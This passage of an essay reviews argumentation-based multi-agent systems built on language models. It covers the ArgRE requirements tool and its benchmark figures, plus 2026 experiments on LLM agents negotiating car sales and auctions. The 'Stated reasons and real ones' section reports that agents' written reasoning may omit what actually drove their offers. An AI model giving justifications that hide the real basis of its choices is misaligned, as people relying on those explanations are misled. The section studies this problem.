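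Small changes to the attacks lead to other results.

| Attacks in the graph | Grounded extension | Does the 500 ms proposal survive? |
|---|---|---|
| the seven above | {a₁, a₅, a₆} | yes |
| the same, without a₆ attacking a₂ | {a₂, a₅, a₆} | no |
| the seven above, plus a₅ attacking a₁ | {a₅, a₆} | no |

The attack from a₆ on a₂ fits none of the three patterns in step 4. The developers attribute it to an extra component, a language model that looks for conflicts between separate debates. But in their main experiments they kept only attacks that the model was at least 85 per cent confident about, and none met that threshold. Whether the 500 millisecond limit is accepted therefore depends on an attack that the system's rules would not have produced. The simplest fix is to let each refinement attack every earlier version of the proposal, as in the last row.

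The solver made no mistake in any of the three cases. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, make the general point that the formal guarantees hold only if the extracted arguments are accurate and complete. Vasileiou and colleagues add that language models do well on separate steps of such work but worse when each step uses the output of the one before, because errors carry over.

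The patterns also favour whoever speaks last. The final refinement has no attackers because the debate is over, so the grounded extension always includes it, even if it answers the last critique badly. A fixed limit of three rounds makes this worse. Mirsky and colleagues similarly object that a fixed number of rounds gives no principled test of whether a discussion has achieved its purpose. Prakken's rules, under which a player may reply to any earlier move, would provide such a test.

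### Five projects

The developers tested *ArgRE* on the car's sensor software, a cash machine, a library system, a class attendance system and a bookkeeping system. They compared it with two earlier multi-agent systems, MARE and iReDev, and with a version of their own in which a language model blended the proposals according to priorities, without an argument graph. They ran each version three times per project.

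| | MARE | iReDev | Without the graph | With the graph, grounded semantics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicable clauses of standards met | 47.6% | 47.8% | 98.2% | 84.7% |
| Similarity in meaning to the original proposals | 89.0% | 92.6% | 94.9% | 94.9% |
| How easy the requirements are to verify, out of 5 | 3.95 | 3.96 | 4.96 | 4.70 |
| Feasibility, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.75 | 4.96 | 4.60 |

The developers' versions with and without the argument graph both easily beat the older systems, so the graph does not account for the improvement. Adding the graph lowered coverage of the standards by 13.5 percentage points, although with so few projects the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.068). The developers explain that the solver drops intermediate proposals, sometimes including the only one that met a particular clause. The graph also raised average running time from 55 to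 140 seconds.

In return, the graph should explain each decision. Three raters scored how well the two versions justified 21 requirements from three of the projects, and gave an average of 4.32 out of 5 with the graph and 3.07 without it. But they saw the graph and a trace of the debate for one version, and only the final list of requirements for the other. The result therefore shows that some explanation is better than none, but not that an argument graph is better than, say, a paragraph of reasons. The raters also agreed with each other only weakly (0.33 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement).

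A more serious weakness is that only 40.9 per cent of accepted requirements had a complete trace back to the original proposal. The share was 71.9 per cent for the bookkeeping project and 19.0 per cent for the car project, where an auditor would most want a complete trace.

In these runs, each debate involved one pair of agents and the graphs had no loops, so the grounded and preferred semantics gave the same results. The developers then added a round in which agents from different debates criticised each other's accepted proposals, which created pairs of arguments that attack each other. The grounded extension shrank to an average of 9.6 arguments, compared with 13.4 for the preferred extension. In the car project, the quick check conflicted with a limit on power consumption. The grounded semantics rejected both and left the decision to a person, while the preferred semantics, with safety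 ranked above energy, kept the quick check. An engineer who wants the software to decide without a person will prefer the second result, but it depends on the ranking, not on anything the agents said.

### How language models bargain

*ArgRE* assumes that its agents defend their positions competently. Other 2026 experiments tested this assumption by letting language models bargain for themselves, much as the agents of the 1990s did.

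Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, had two copies of the model Qwen3-235B negotiate the sale of a car. The contract had ten terms, including price, colour, warranty and delivery date, and each side had its own private priorities. In some trials the researchers told one or both sides what the other cared about most. They ran 100 trials per condition and scored each deal from 0 (no better than walking away) to 1 (the best possible).

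| Who knew the other's priorities | Buyer's score | Seller's score | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| the buyer | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| the seller | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

Sellers who knew what their buyers wanted did worse than uninformed sellers, and their buyers did better. A seller who knows that the buyer badly wants an extended warranty should be able to ask for a higher price in return, but the informed sellers gave way on what the buyers wanted and got little back. When the researchers required each agent to name something to give and something to ask for before every offer, the deals were no more efficient, and the share of failed negotiations among informed agents rose from 13 to 20 per cent.

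Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer who knew the demand for a product bargained with a seller who did not. The models reached agreement 98.9 per cent of the time, but took an average of 2.98 rounds, while game theory predicts 1.25. The weakest models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2 per cent of negotiations and the strongest in 0.0 per cent, so this failure may disappear as models improve.

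The division of the gains depended on which company made the model. When a model negotiated with a copy of itself, the buyer's average share was 40 per cent with OpenAI's models, 50 per cent with Google's and 70 per cent with Alibaba's. The facts of the negotiation were the same for all three, so they cannot explain the difference. An explanation of a supplier's small share would need to include which company's model had bargained for it.

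Language models do not always bid exactly what an item is worth to them, even when the rules make that the best strategy. Fan and Toni based their honesty reward on the Vickrey auction, which has such rules. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, tested two language models in an auction of the same family, 30 times each. One bid its exact valuation every time, while the other did so in 3.3 per cent of trials, though it was usually close. The auction still gave the item to the right bidder every time.

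Albayaydh and Zhao also put a program between the agents to check each message against the rules of the negotiation before passing it on. Outcomes then varied less for both models. Such a program can enforce the rules of a dialogue game, since those refer only to what the players say, not to whether they mean it.

### Stated reasons and real ones

Mirsky and colleagues warn that a language model's step-by-step reasoning may leave out factors that influenced its answer, and that a fluent justification can persuade people without identifying the real basis of a recommendation.

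The car negotiations offer some evidence of this gap. Cosentino and colleagues used another language model to extract each agent's beliefs about the other side from the reasoning it wrote before its offers. Informed agents described the other side's priorities accurately, with scores above 0.7 by the middle of the negotiation. But the agents' own priorities predicted the final price only weakly, while the first price mentioned predicted it strongly. A seller who read the buyer's reasoning would find a sensible discussion of preferences, but might never learn that the opening price was a better predictor of the final one. The researchers did not vary the opening price themselves, so its link to the final price may partly reflect other factors. They also did not test whether the agents' reasoning acknowledged the opening price's influence.

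Liang and Xu found another influence that the stated reasons may not reveal. When they removed free text and allowed only numerical offers, the buyer's share with GPT-5 mini rose from 41.9 to 51.3 per cent, while the split with Google's mid-range and top models shifted towards the seller. Free text therefore affected who gained, and the direction depended on the model. If the arguments had worked only by conveying facts about costs and demand, the shift should have been similar for all the models.

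How much this matters depends on what decides the dispute. In X-CORE, a verifier function checks each argument and the shared graph determines which argument wins. Belle may want the seat because she is tired, but if she correctly says that she is older, her motive makes no difference. Raymond and colleagues even let their programs choose at random among their true arguments, and the explanation still accurately described why one side won.

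*ArgRE* is partly like this. The solver accepts a requirement because of the attacks in the graph, so the graph accurately explains the solver's choice. But language models decided which objections to raise, when to drop them and whether a refinement had answered them, and no verifier function checked those decisions. The graph shows that the efficiency agent accepted the final design, but it would look the same if the cause was a general tendency to agree by the third round.

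An engineer who doubts the result can delete an attack, and the solver recalculates the accepted set in under a second. This shows what the solver would have accepted from the same arguments, but not what the agents would have argued or conceded without that objection. To find that out, the developers would have had to remove the objection, rerun the debate many times and count how often the agents still reached the same agreement, which they did not do. The same test would suit any system that offers its agents' arguments as the explanation of a decision.
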